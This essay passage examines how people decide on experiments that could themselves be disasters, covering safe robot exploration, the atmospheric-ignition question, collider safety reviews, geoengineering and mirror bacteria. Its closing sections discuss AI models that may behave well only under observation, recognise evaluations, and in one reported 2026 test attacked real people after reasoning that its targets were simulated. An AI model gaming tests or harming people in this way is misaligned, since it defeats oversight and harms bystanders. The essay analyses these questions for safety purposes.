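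To explore safely, a robot has to check both that it can reach a place safely and that it can return. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), a simulated rover explored a patch of Mars next to a crater. When it didn't check whether it could return, it soon reached a spot with no safe path to its next target. When it checked only whether it could return, it wrongly concluded that it could reach every place. When it checked both, it explored more than 80% of the ground it could safely reach and stayed out of the crater.

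A current successor, *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), starts the agent with a cautious policy learned from past data or a simulator, instead of in a safe place. Before each action, the agent makes a pessimistic estimate of the harm that would follow if it took the action and then switched to the cautious policy. If that estimate plus the harm it has already done reaches its safety budget, it switches immediately. For example, if the budget is 10 and the agent has already done 4 units of harm, it may take an action whose estimate is 5, but not one whose estimate is 7. It tries bolder plans only in a learned model of the world.

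Wendl and colleagues prove that the agent probably stays within its budget throughout learning and still approaches the best safe policy. They also tested it on physical robots. The proof requires that the cautious policy is safe, that the agent knows how abruptly the world can change, and that it gets a fresh start after each episode. The village's cautious policy is to grow the old crop. But on a pessimistic estimate, the village would lose everything if it planted the new crop once and then went back to the old one, so an agent of this kind would never plant the new crop.

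### Dangers that resemble nothing safe

The walker on the lake can learn about thin ice while still standing on thick ice, because the ice thins gradually and its thickness can be measured along the way. The villagers have no similar measurement to make for the blight, because a healthy plot of the old crop has no margin of safety that shrinks as they move towards the new one.

They could still look for crops that resemble the new one, but they would have to decide which resemblances matter. The new crop may be almost identical to a hundred harmless ones in height, leaf and taste, but the danger depends on whether the seed carries the fungus, which they don't know. Plaut and colleagues raise the same difficulty with spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm normally carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good measure of similarity would have to treat the two spots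 as very different, and only someone who already knew about the jump could design such a measure.

Mentors also have to get their knowledge from somewhere. People know which mushrooms are deadly largely because somebody once ate them. This worked because the mushrooms killed only those who ate them, and others survived to pass on the news. A mentor who has merely never tried something can keep an agent away from it, as Cohen and Hutter's theorem allows, but she can't tell the agent whether it is dangerous. Both the prudent village and the needlessly timid one in the earlier example could have had such a mentor.

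If nobody has ever tried an act and it could ruin everyone, nobody can learn about it from someone else's experience. Anyone who wants evidence about it has to find out whether something similar has already happened in nature.

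## How have people decided when the experiment itself might be the disaster?

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller raised the fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, as Wiescher and Langanke (2024) recount in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. If a bomb made the air hot enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, or join together, the energy they released might heat the surrounding air until it fused too, and the reaction could spread around the world. The only direct way to find out was to explode a bomb, but the physicists who built the first one could look for a natural experiment in the stars, which shine with the energy released when light nuclei fuse.

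### Could a bomb ignite the air?

A fusion fire can spread only if newly heated air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it. Most of the loss is radiation from fast-moving electrons, which escapes because air is so transparent. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the comparison in a 1946 Los Alamos report, LA-602. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger. For example, they assumed that two nitrogen nuclei react whenever they touch, and that all the energy released stays in the air nearby. Even then, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. A very large fireball would retain more of its radiation, but its electrons would also lose energy to the light that hit them.

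Bethe (1946), who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, gave the public a simpler argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a bomb would not ignite the air or water around it. Bombs of that time heated the surrounding air or water to about a million degrees, while the centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million. Stars also contain the elements that are common in air and water, but even in a star, the reaction between hydrogen and carbon would take millions of years to use up the carbon, at least 10¹⁴ times longer than an explosion. Stars keep burning because their radiation escapes slowly, whereas a small fireball loses its radiation almost at once. Bethe calculated that even at 20 million degrees, fusion in water would release energy at least 10²⁶ times too slowly to replace that loss.

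Bethe treated the stars as supplementary evidence, because what physicists knew about temperatures inside them was partly theoretical. He relied mainly on theoretical calculations based on quantum mechanics, using a theory that laboratory experiments on light nuclei had always confirmed. He also wrote that any improved bomb would need a new review before it was tested.

The United States exploded the first bomb in the Trinity test of July 1945, about a year before LA-602. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* describes a 1991 interview in which Bethe said that physicists knew by the time of the test that ignition was impossible. Their conclusion has held up. In the 1970s the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory reported that very conservative calculations had ruled out ignition, even for bombs of unrealistically high power.

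The physicists were not always right about their bombs, however. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes the Castle Bravo test of 1954. Its designers at Los Alamos predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out the reactions of one form of lithium. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew. An error of that size would have made no difference to the ignition argument, which had a margin of many powers of ten. The greater worry was a process nobody had thought of. LA-602 mentions a "distant probability" that burning might spread in some more complicated way, and calls for further work.

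### Where "three in a million" came from

In a 1959 magazine article, the novelist Pearl Buck described an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders. She wrote that Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world had proved to be more than about three in a million, and that calculation "proved the figures slightly less". People often repeat three in a million as the scientists' estimate of the chance.

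So three in a million was a limit on acceptable risk, and a journalist reported it second-hand fourteen years after the test. In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, cited it in the *Bulletin* as a probability. Bethe replied that there was never any such probability and that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible".

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent 2003) examines the figure and finds nothing in LA-602 that resembles a risk estimate or could be used to derive one. When Kent asked Bethe about it through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and called it far too large. But Compton never corrected Buck's account, and Kent infers that Compton probably did say something of the kind. If so, one of the project's leaders was willing to accept an expected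 loss of about 7,000 of the roughly 2.3 billion people then alive, not counting anyone born later.

Bethe and Compton were answering different questions when Bethe said "impossible" and Compton said "three in a million." Bethe was reporting what followed from the physics. Someone deciding whether to go ahead also needs to know how likely it is that the physics or the calculation is wrong, and nobody at Los Alamos seems to have estimated that.

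### Collisions that have already happened

In the 1990s Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was building the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine for smashing gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. In a published comment, the physicist Frank Wilczek mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that such collisions might produce strangelets. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) traces how public alarm grew from this comment, although Wilczek had called a disaster "not plausible".

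A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks found in ordinary nuclei. If a strangelet were stable and had a negative charge, it would attract ordinary nuclei and convert them, and might keep growing until it consumed the Earth. People also worried that a collider might make a black hole, or that empty space is not in its most stable state, so a violent enough collision could make it collapse into a more stable one and destroy everything.

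Wilczek reviewed these scenarios with Jaffe, Busza and another physicist in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. They argued that a strangelet disaster would require four conditions to hold at once, and theory counted against each one. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last, the lumps would have to be negatively charged, and a collider would have to be able to make them.

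They also used evidence from cosmic rays, which are fast particles that collide with one another and with other matter in space. An earlier study had estimated that about 10⁴⁷ collisions comparable to RHIC's had taken place in the part of the universe that could have affected us. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ in its lifetime. If such collisions could destroy empty space, a natural one should have done so long ago. Dividing the number of RHIC collisions by the number of natural ones gives an upper bound of about 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the risk from RHIC.

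The comparison was less exact for strangelets. Iron nuclei have struck iron nuclei on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times without destroying the Moon, but RHIC would use gold, which is much rarer in cosmic rays. Also, a strangelet made when a cosmic ray hits the stationary Moon would fly off at high speed and may break up, while two beams that meet head-on can leave one almost at rest.

Another group of physicists, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide in deep space. Some of those collisions would leave slow strangelets, which would drift into clouds of gas and end up inside new stars. A dangerous strangelet would convert its star in an explosion resembling a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, so dangerous strangelets must be very rare or nonexistent.

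This evidence also has a gap. A strangelet that lasted longer than about a ten-millionth of a second but decayed before it reached a star could do harm at RHIC and leave no trace in the sky. Kent (2000) examined loopholes of this kind in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. Jaffe and colleagues answered that "no limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions", and said they relied mainly on theory. They also pointed out that a loophole in the cosmic-ray evidence does not make dangerous strangelets any more likely to exist.

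### What counts as a small enough risk?

Kent objected more strongly to how physicists described their results. Dar and colleagues derived an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ on the chance of a fast catastrophe during RHIC's ten-year life, and wrote that it was safe to run the machine for 500 million years. If the true risk were equal to the bound, the chance of destroying the Earth over those 50 million ten-year runs would be about 63%.

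In the first version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues said that a bound of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, they removed such remarks, tightened their bounds, and declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable. Kent multiplied the bounds by a world population of 6 billion, which gave 120 expected deaths for Dar and colleagues' main bound and 60,000 for the most cautious of the revised bounds.

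These figures are upper bounds, as Kent stresses, not estimates of how many people RHIC was likely to kill. But the physicists presented the bounds as sufficient reassurance on their own. Kent argued that, to be consistent with existing policy on radiation hazards, the risk would have to be no more than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even for someone who gave no weight to future generations. He also wanted people without a stake in the experiment to agree on the limit in advance. Brookhaven went ahead, and as Kent understood it, the US government had approved the experiment partly on the basis of the original review.

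CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, raised the question again because it would reach higher energies. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, estimated how often cosmic rays had already caused comparable collisions. A cosmic ray hitting a stationary target needs an energy of about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match an LHC collision. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of these strike each square centimetre of the Earth every second. Over the Earth's surface of about 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres, that is 250,000 a second, or more than 3 × 10²² since the planet formed. The LHC's two main detectors would each record about 10¹⁷ collisions. Cosmic rays had therefore already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth alone, and about 10³¹ in the visible universe.

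As with RHIC, the speeds are different. A tiny black hole made by a cosmic ray would probably shoot straight through the Earth if it had no electric charge, but one made at the LHC might be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues dealt with this in stages:

- Under Einstein's theory of gravity, the LHC could not make black holes at all. It could do so only if space has extra dimensions of a particular kind.
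- Any black hole it did make should evaporate almost immediately, as Stephen Hawking predicted.
- If black holes didn't evaporate but had a charge, the Earth and the Sun would have stopped the ones made by cosmic rays, and both have survived for billions of years.
- If they had no charge, white dwarfs and neutron stars would still have stopped them, because these stars are extremely dense. A black hole that could eat the Earth quickly would have eaten such stars too, but astronomers can see old ones.

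The later stages matter because no experiment had detected Hawking's radiation. Some physicists had proposed that a collider could test his theory by making black holes, so a safety case that depended only on evaporation would have assumed the answer to a question the machine might help settle.

### When the argument is less reliable than its answer

CERN's physicists published no probability of disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the reviewers, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. Ord and colleagues argue that nobody should take a number like that at face value, however good the physics, because a safety report gives the probability of disaster assuming the report's argument is sound, and it might not be.

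Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of disaster. The second term is then one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times the report's figure. The table shows how the total changes with each number.

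| Risk according to the report | Chance of a flaw | Chance of disaster if there is a flaw | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 1.001 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁴⁰ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 1.000 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10% | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 9.99% |

Reducing the calculated risk from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁴⁰ in the first two rows lowers the overall risk by only a tenth of a percent. Better calculations of the same kind don't help once the chance of a flaw dominates. The last row shows why the correction matters mainly for tiny probabilities.

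A one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them got the scrutiny that papers in leading journals get. Dar and colleagues' argument about RHIC took about 30 steps. If each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

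The RHIC safety case also had a gap. In 2005, after the machine had been running for about five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the argument from the Earth's survival ignored the bias in what survivors can observe. They repaired the argument with evidence about when planets form. In a universe that destroyed planets often, most surviving observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed rather late. They concluded that the risk was below 10⁻¹² a year. Ord and colleagues count the original omission as a demonstrated flaw. If Thomas is right that survival is itself evidence of safety, the original argument was stronger than they suggest.

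Ord and colleagues asked what it would take for the LHC's risk to be acceptable. With 6.5 billion people alive and a limit of 1,000 expected deaths, the chance of a serious flaw in the safety argument multiplied by the chance of disaster given such a flaw must be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the chance of a serious flaw is one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it "overly bold" to assume a chance that low without a substantive argument.

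The dispute is about this last probability. A flaw in a safety argument doesn't make its conclusion false. If the calculation about neutron stars contained a mistake, a disaster at the LHC would still require extra dimensions of the right kind, black holes that don't evaporate, a way for them to lose their charge, and rapid growth. If each had one chance in 100, and they were independent, the chance of all four would be 10⁻⁸. The fourth row of the table shows that a flaw would then hardly matter. They may well not be independent, since physics strange enough to allow one of them could allow several. Still, 0.15% seems much too high for this mechanism. Ord and colleagues are right that 10⁻⁴⁰ is not believable as an overall risk, but their example does not show that the risk was anywhere near one in a million.

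They also accept that several independent arguments can reduce the problem, and they praise the LHC review for using them. If three independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. But if there is a one-in-100,000 chance that they share a mistake, the chance that all three fail can't be lower than that.

To the objection that this reasoning could forbid even dropping a pencil, Ord and colleagues reply that the far-fetched risks of dropping it and of not dropping it cancel out, much as in the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager. They also address possible flaws in their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion is correct, the remaining 10% still gives a risk of about one in ten million.

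The LHC has been colliding protons since 2009 without disaster. Survival was almost certain whether the risk was 10⁻⁴⁰ or 10⁻⁶, so it should barely change anyone's opinion about which estimate was closer.

### A trial that lasts too long

The third case is a proposal to cool the Earth by spraying reflective droplets into the stratosphere. In "A Test for Geoengineering?", published in *Science* in 2010, Alan Robock and colleagues argued that nobody could test this without full-scale deployment. The first of their two reasons is that researchers can use a small trial to see how droplets form in clean air, but a real programme would keep adding material to an existing cloud. The new material would tend to make existing droplets larger, and large droplets reflect less sunlight for their weight and fall sooner. To measure this, researchers would need a lasting cloud, which winds would carry far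 from where it started.

The second reason is that weather varies so much from year to year. Suppose that rainfall in some region typically varies by 10% of its average, and that a full programme would reduce it by 5%. To distinguish the change from chance, the effect should be at least twice the uncertainty in the average, so the number of years needed is

n = (2 × 10 / 5)² = 16

With a trial a tenth as large, the effect is 0.5% and getting an answer takes 1,600 years. If the harm is proportional to the amount sprayed, the smaller trial does a tenth of the damage each year but lasts a hundred times as long, so it does ten times as much damage in total. Robock and colleagues warned that a test big enough to be informative could disrupt food production for large numbers of people.

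Injecting sulphur into the stratosphere to cool the planet also has a natural precedent. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put millions of tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the planet by about half a degree for a year or so. This is good evidence that the method would cool the Earth. It is less informative about side effects, because an eruption is a single pulse and a deliberate programme would continue for decades.

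Supporters of research reply that a trial can be useful without answering every question. Douglas MacMynowski, David Keith and colleagues argued in 2011 that releases well below full scale could reveal part of the climate's response. Small experiments can also measure how particles behave, which improves the models used to predict larger effects. This reply is fair for chemistry and droplet size but weaker for regional rainfall, where the problem of noise that Robock raised remains.

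Governments haven't agreed on what to allow. In May 2025 the British research agency ARIA announced about £57 million for studying ways to cool the climate, including some small outdoor experiments. One plan was to carry milligrams of mineral dust up by balloon and bring them back down. That same year, Florida banned the release of substances meant to alter the weather or climate. An experiment with a few milligrams is safe because it is too small to affect the climate, but that also means it can't show what a full programme would do to harvests.

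Unlike the blight, a bad trial here would be partly reversible. The droplets fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so their cooling effect would fade if people stopped releasing them. But any famine deaths would be permanent, and if a programme had been offsetting a lot of warming, stopping it suddenly would bring that warming back fast.

### An organism that nature never made

Proteins in every known organism are built almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have both reversed. In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 co-authors, some of whom had earlier hoped to make one, warned in *Science* that nobody should.

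They worried that a mirror bacterium might escape much of the immune system in people, animals and plants, because living things recognise and destroy bacteria largely with molecules that fit other molecules of the right handedness. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect it, and many predators might be unable to digest it. If it got out and could feed itself, it might spread widely and cause deadly infections, and there would be no obvious way to remove it.

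The decisive test would be to make a mirror bacterium and see whether it grows and infects. No mirror organism is known, so Adamala and colleagues had to reason from what was known about its molecular parts. Laboratory work had shown that enzymes which break down ordinary proteins work poorly on mirror ones, and that mirror proteins provoke weak antibody responses. The group also argued that a mirror bacterium would not necessarily starve, even though most food has the wrong handedness for it, because some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness and ordinary bacteria can live on them.

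Each of these facts came from an experiment that could not start an outbreak. They support the warning but don't prove it, because nobody knows whether all the parts would work in a living cell outside a laboratory. Researchers could learn more by studying a mirror organism in a sealed laboratory, but everyone's safety would then depend on its never escaping. Adamala and colleagues concluded that mirror organisms should not be made, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

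Other researchers objected to how far the restrictions might reach. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that a complete mirror cell is a distant prospect and that work on mirror molecules is valuable in its own right. Such molecules could make long-lasting drugs because the body is slow to break them down. Adamala and colleagues also wanted to leave most of this work alone, so the dispute is mainly about which steps toward a whole cell to restrict. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium in 2025.

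Following the recommendation not to proceed would give up less here than it would have at RHIC or the LHC. Chemists can make mirror molecules without a mirror organism, and Adamala and colleagues estimated that the organism was at least a decade away. If making it would bring a benefit worth a thousandth of the possible loss, refusing is justified once the probability of that loss exceeds about 0.1%. The evidence about immunity and nutrition seems enough to put the probability above that.

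### Giving an AI a real chance to misbehave

The warning about advanced AI is that a system might take power or cause mass harm if it had a real opportunity. It might behave well only where people could stop it, so the decisive test would be to give it a real opportunity. If the warning is true, that test would cause the disaster.

Joe Carlsmith sets out the problem in his 2025 essay "Giving AIs safe motivations". Developers can train and test a system on safe inputs, where bad behaviour would do limited harm, but they need it to behave well on dangerous inputs, where bad behaviour would succeed. So they have to get good behaviour to carry over from safe inputs to dangerous ones without first practising on the dangerous ones. Carlsmith thinks this may be possible. He hopes researchers can make sure a system isn't faking good behaviour on safe inputs, and then study how behaviour carries over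 between different kinds of safe input, where they can survive mistakes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much more pessimistic in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers can learn from their mistakes only until an AI is capable of overpowering humanity, after which their methods have to work on the first try. They compare this with a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't repair once it is far away. They think the situation changes so much when an AI gains that capability that earlier success is poor evidence the methods will still work, and that people should not build such systems.

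The closest thing they offer to a natural experiment is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more descendants, but people invented contraception once they had the means. This shows that a process can shape behaviour in one environment and get different behaviour in another. But it is a single case, and unlike natural selection, a developer can choose the training examples and look at the results.

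Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives those who think evidence does carry over more than an analogy to rely on. It considers whether the company's own AI models might have severe hidden misalignment, meaning goals or tendencies that conflict badly with what their developers intended. Anthropic argues that this is very unlikely, citing its experience with earlier models, its knowledge of how it trained the current ones, and its test results. If a model has behaved well in a thousand varied situations, it is reasonable to expect it to behave well in the next one too. But Anthropic also lists as limitations that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A small trial can't reveal the first kind of danger, because it appears only above some threshold.

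Ord and colleagues' reply to CERN applies less to advanced AI, because nobody puts that risk at one in a billion. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) similarly argues that the worry about chasing tiny probabilities isn't relevant to AI, since the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny". The disagreement about AI is over the main estimate, and it depends on how much people can learn from a safe test.

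### When a system recognises the test

Unlike gold nuclei, an AI system may behave differently when it is being checked for danger. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

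Suppose there is a 20% probability that a system is dangerous, meaning that it would misbehave if it had a real chance to. A dangerous system misbehaves in 90% of the tests it doesn't recognise and in none of those it does. A safe system always behaves well. The table shows what to conclude from one pass.

| Share of tests that a dangerous system recognises | Chance that it passes | Probability that the system is dangerous, after a pass |
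|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 2.4% |
| 43% | 48.7% | 10.9% |
| 96% | 96.4% | 19.4% |

In the last row the test is almost worthless, because a dangerous system would pass it nearly as reliably as a safe one.

That row doesn't apply directly to AISI's result, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and still act exactly as it would have otherwise. The 43% comes from a different measurement, which cheema (2026) discusses in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In that share of Anthropic's audit transcripts, investigators who examined the model's internal workings linked some choice it made to its treating the situation as a test. Even this doesn't show that the choice was better than it would otherwise have been. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction, which one would need to use the table.

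Repeating the tests may help. If a dangerous system failed to recognise 4% of its tests as tests, and those were as revealing as the others, it would pass 100 in a row less than 3% of the time. A perfect record would lower the probability that the system is dangerous from 20% to about 0.6%. But the tests it fails to recognise may be the least important ones. A scenario in which the system could seize control of a laboratory is easy to recognise as a test, because hardly anyone would arrange it in reality. If the system recognises every scenario of that kind, even thousands of passes provide no evidence about how it would behave in a real one.

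A failed test is different, because a system that only pretends to be safe has no reason to misbehave when it thinks it is being tested. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give a reason to take a failure seriously even if the system believed nothing was real. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. When the researchers recreated the situation in a simulation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies and advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes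 the situation as simulated.
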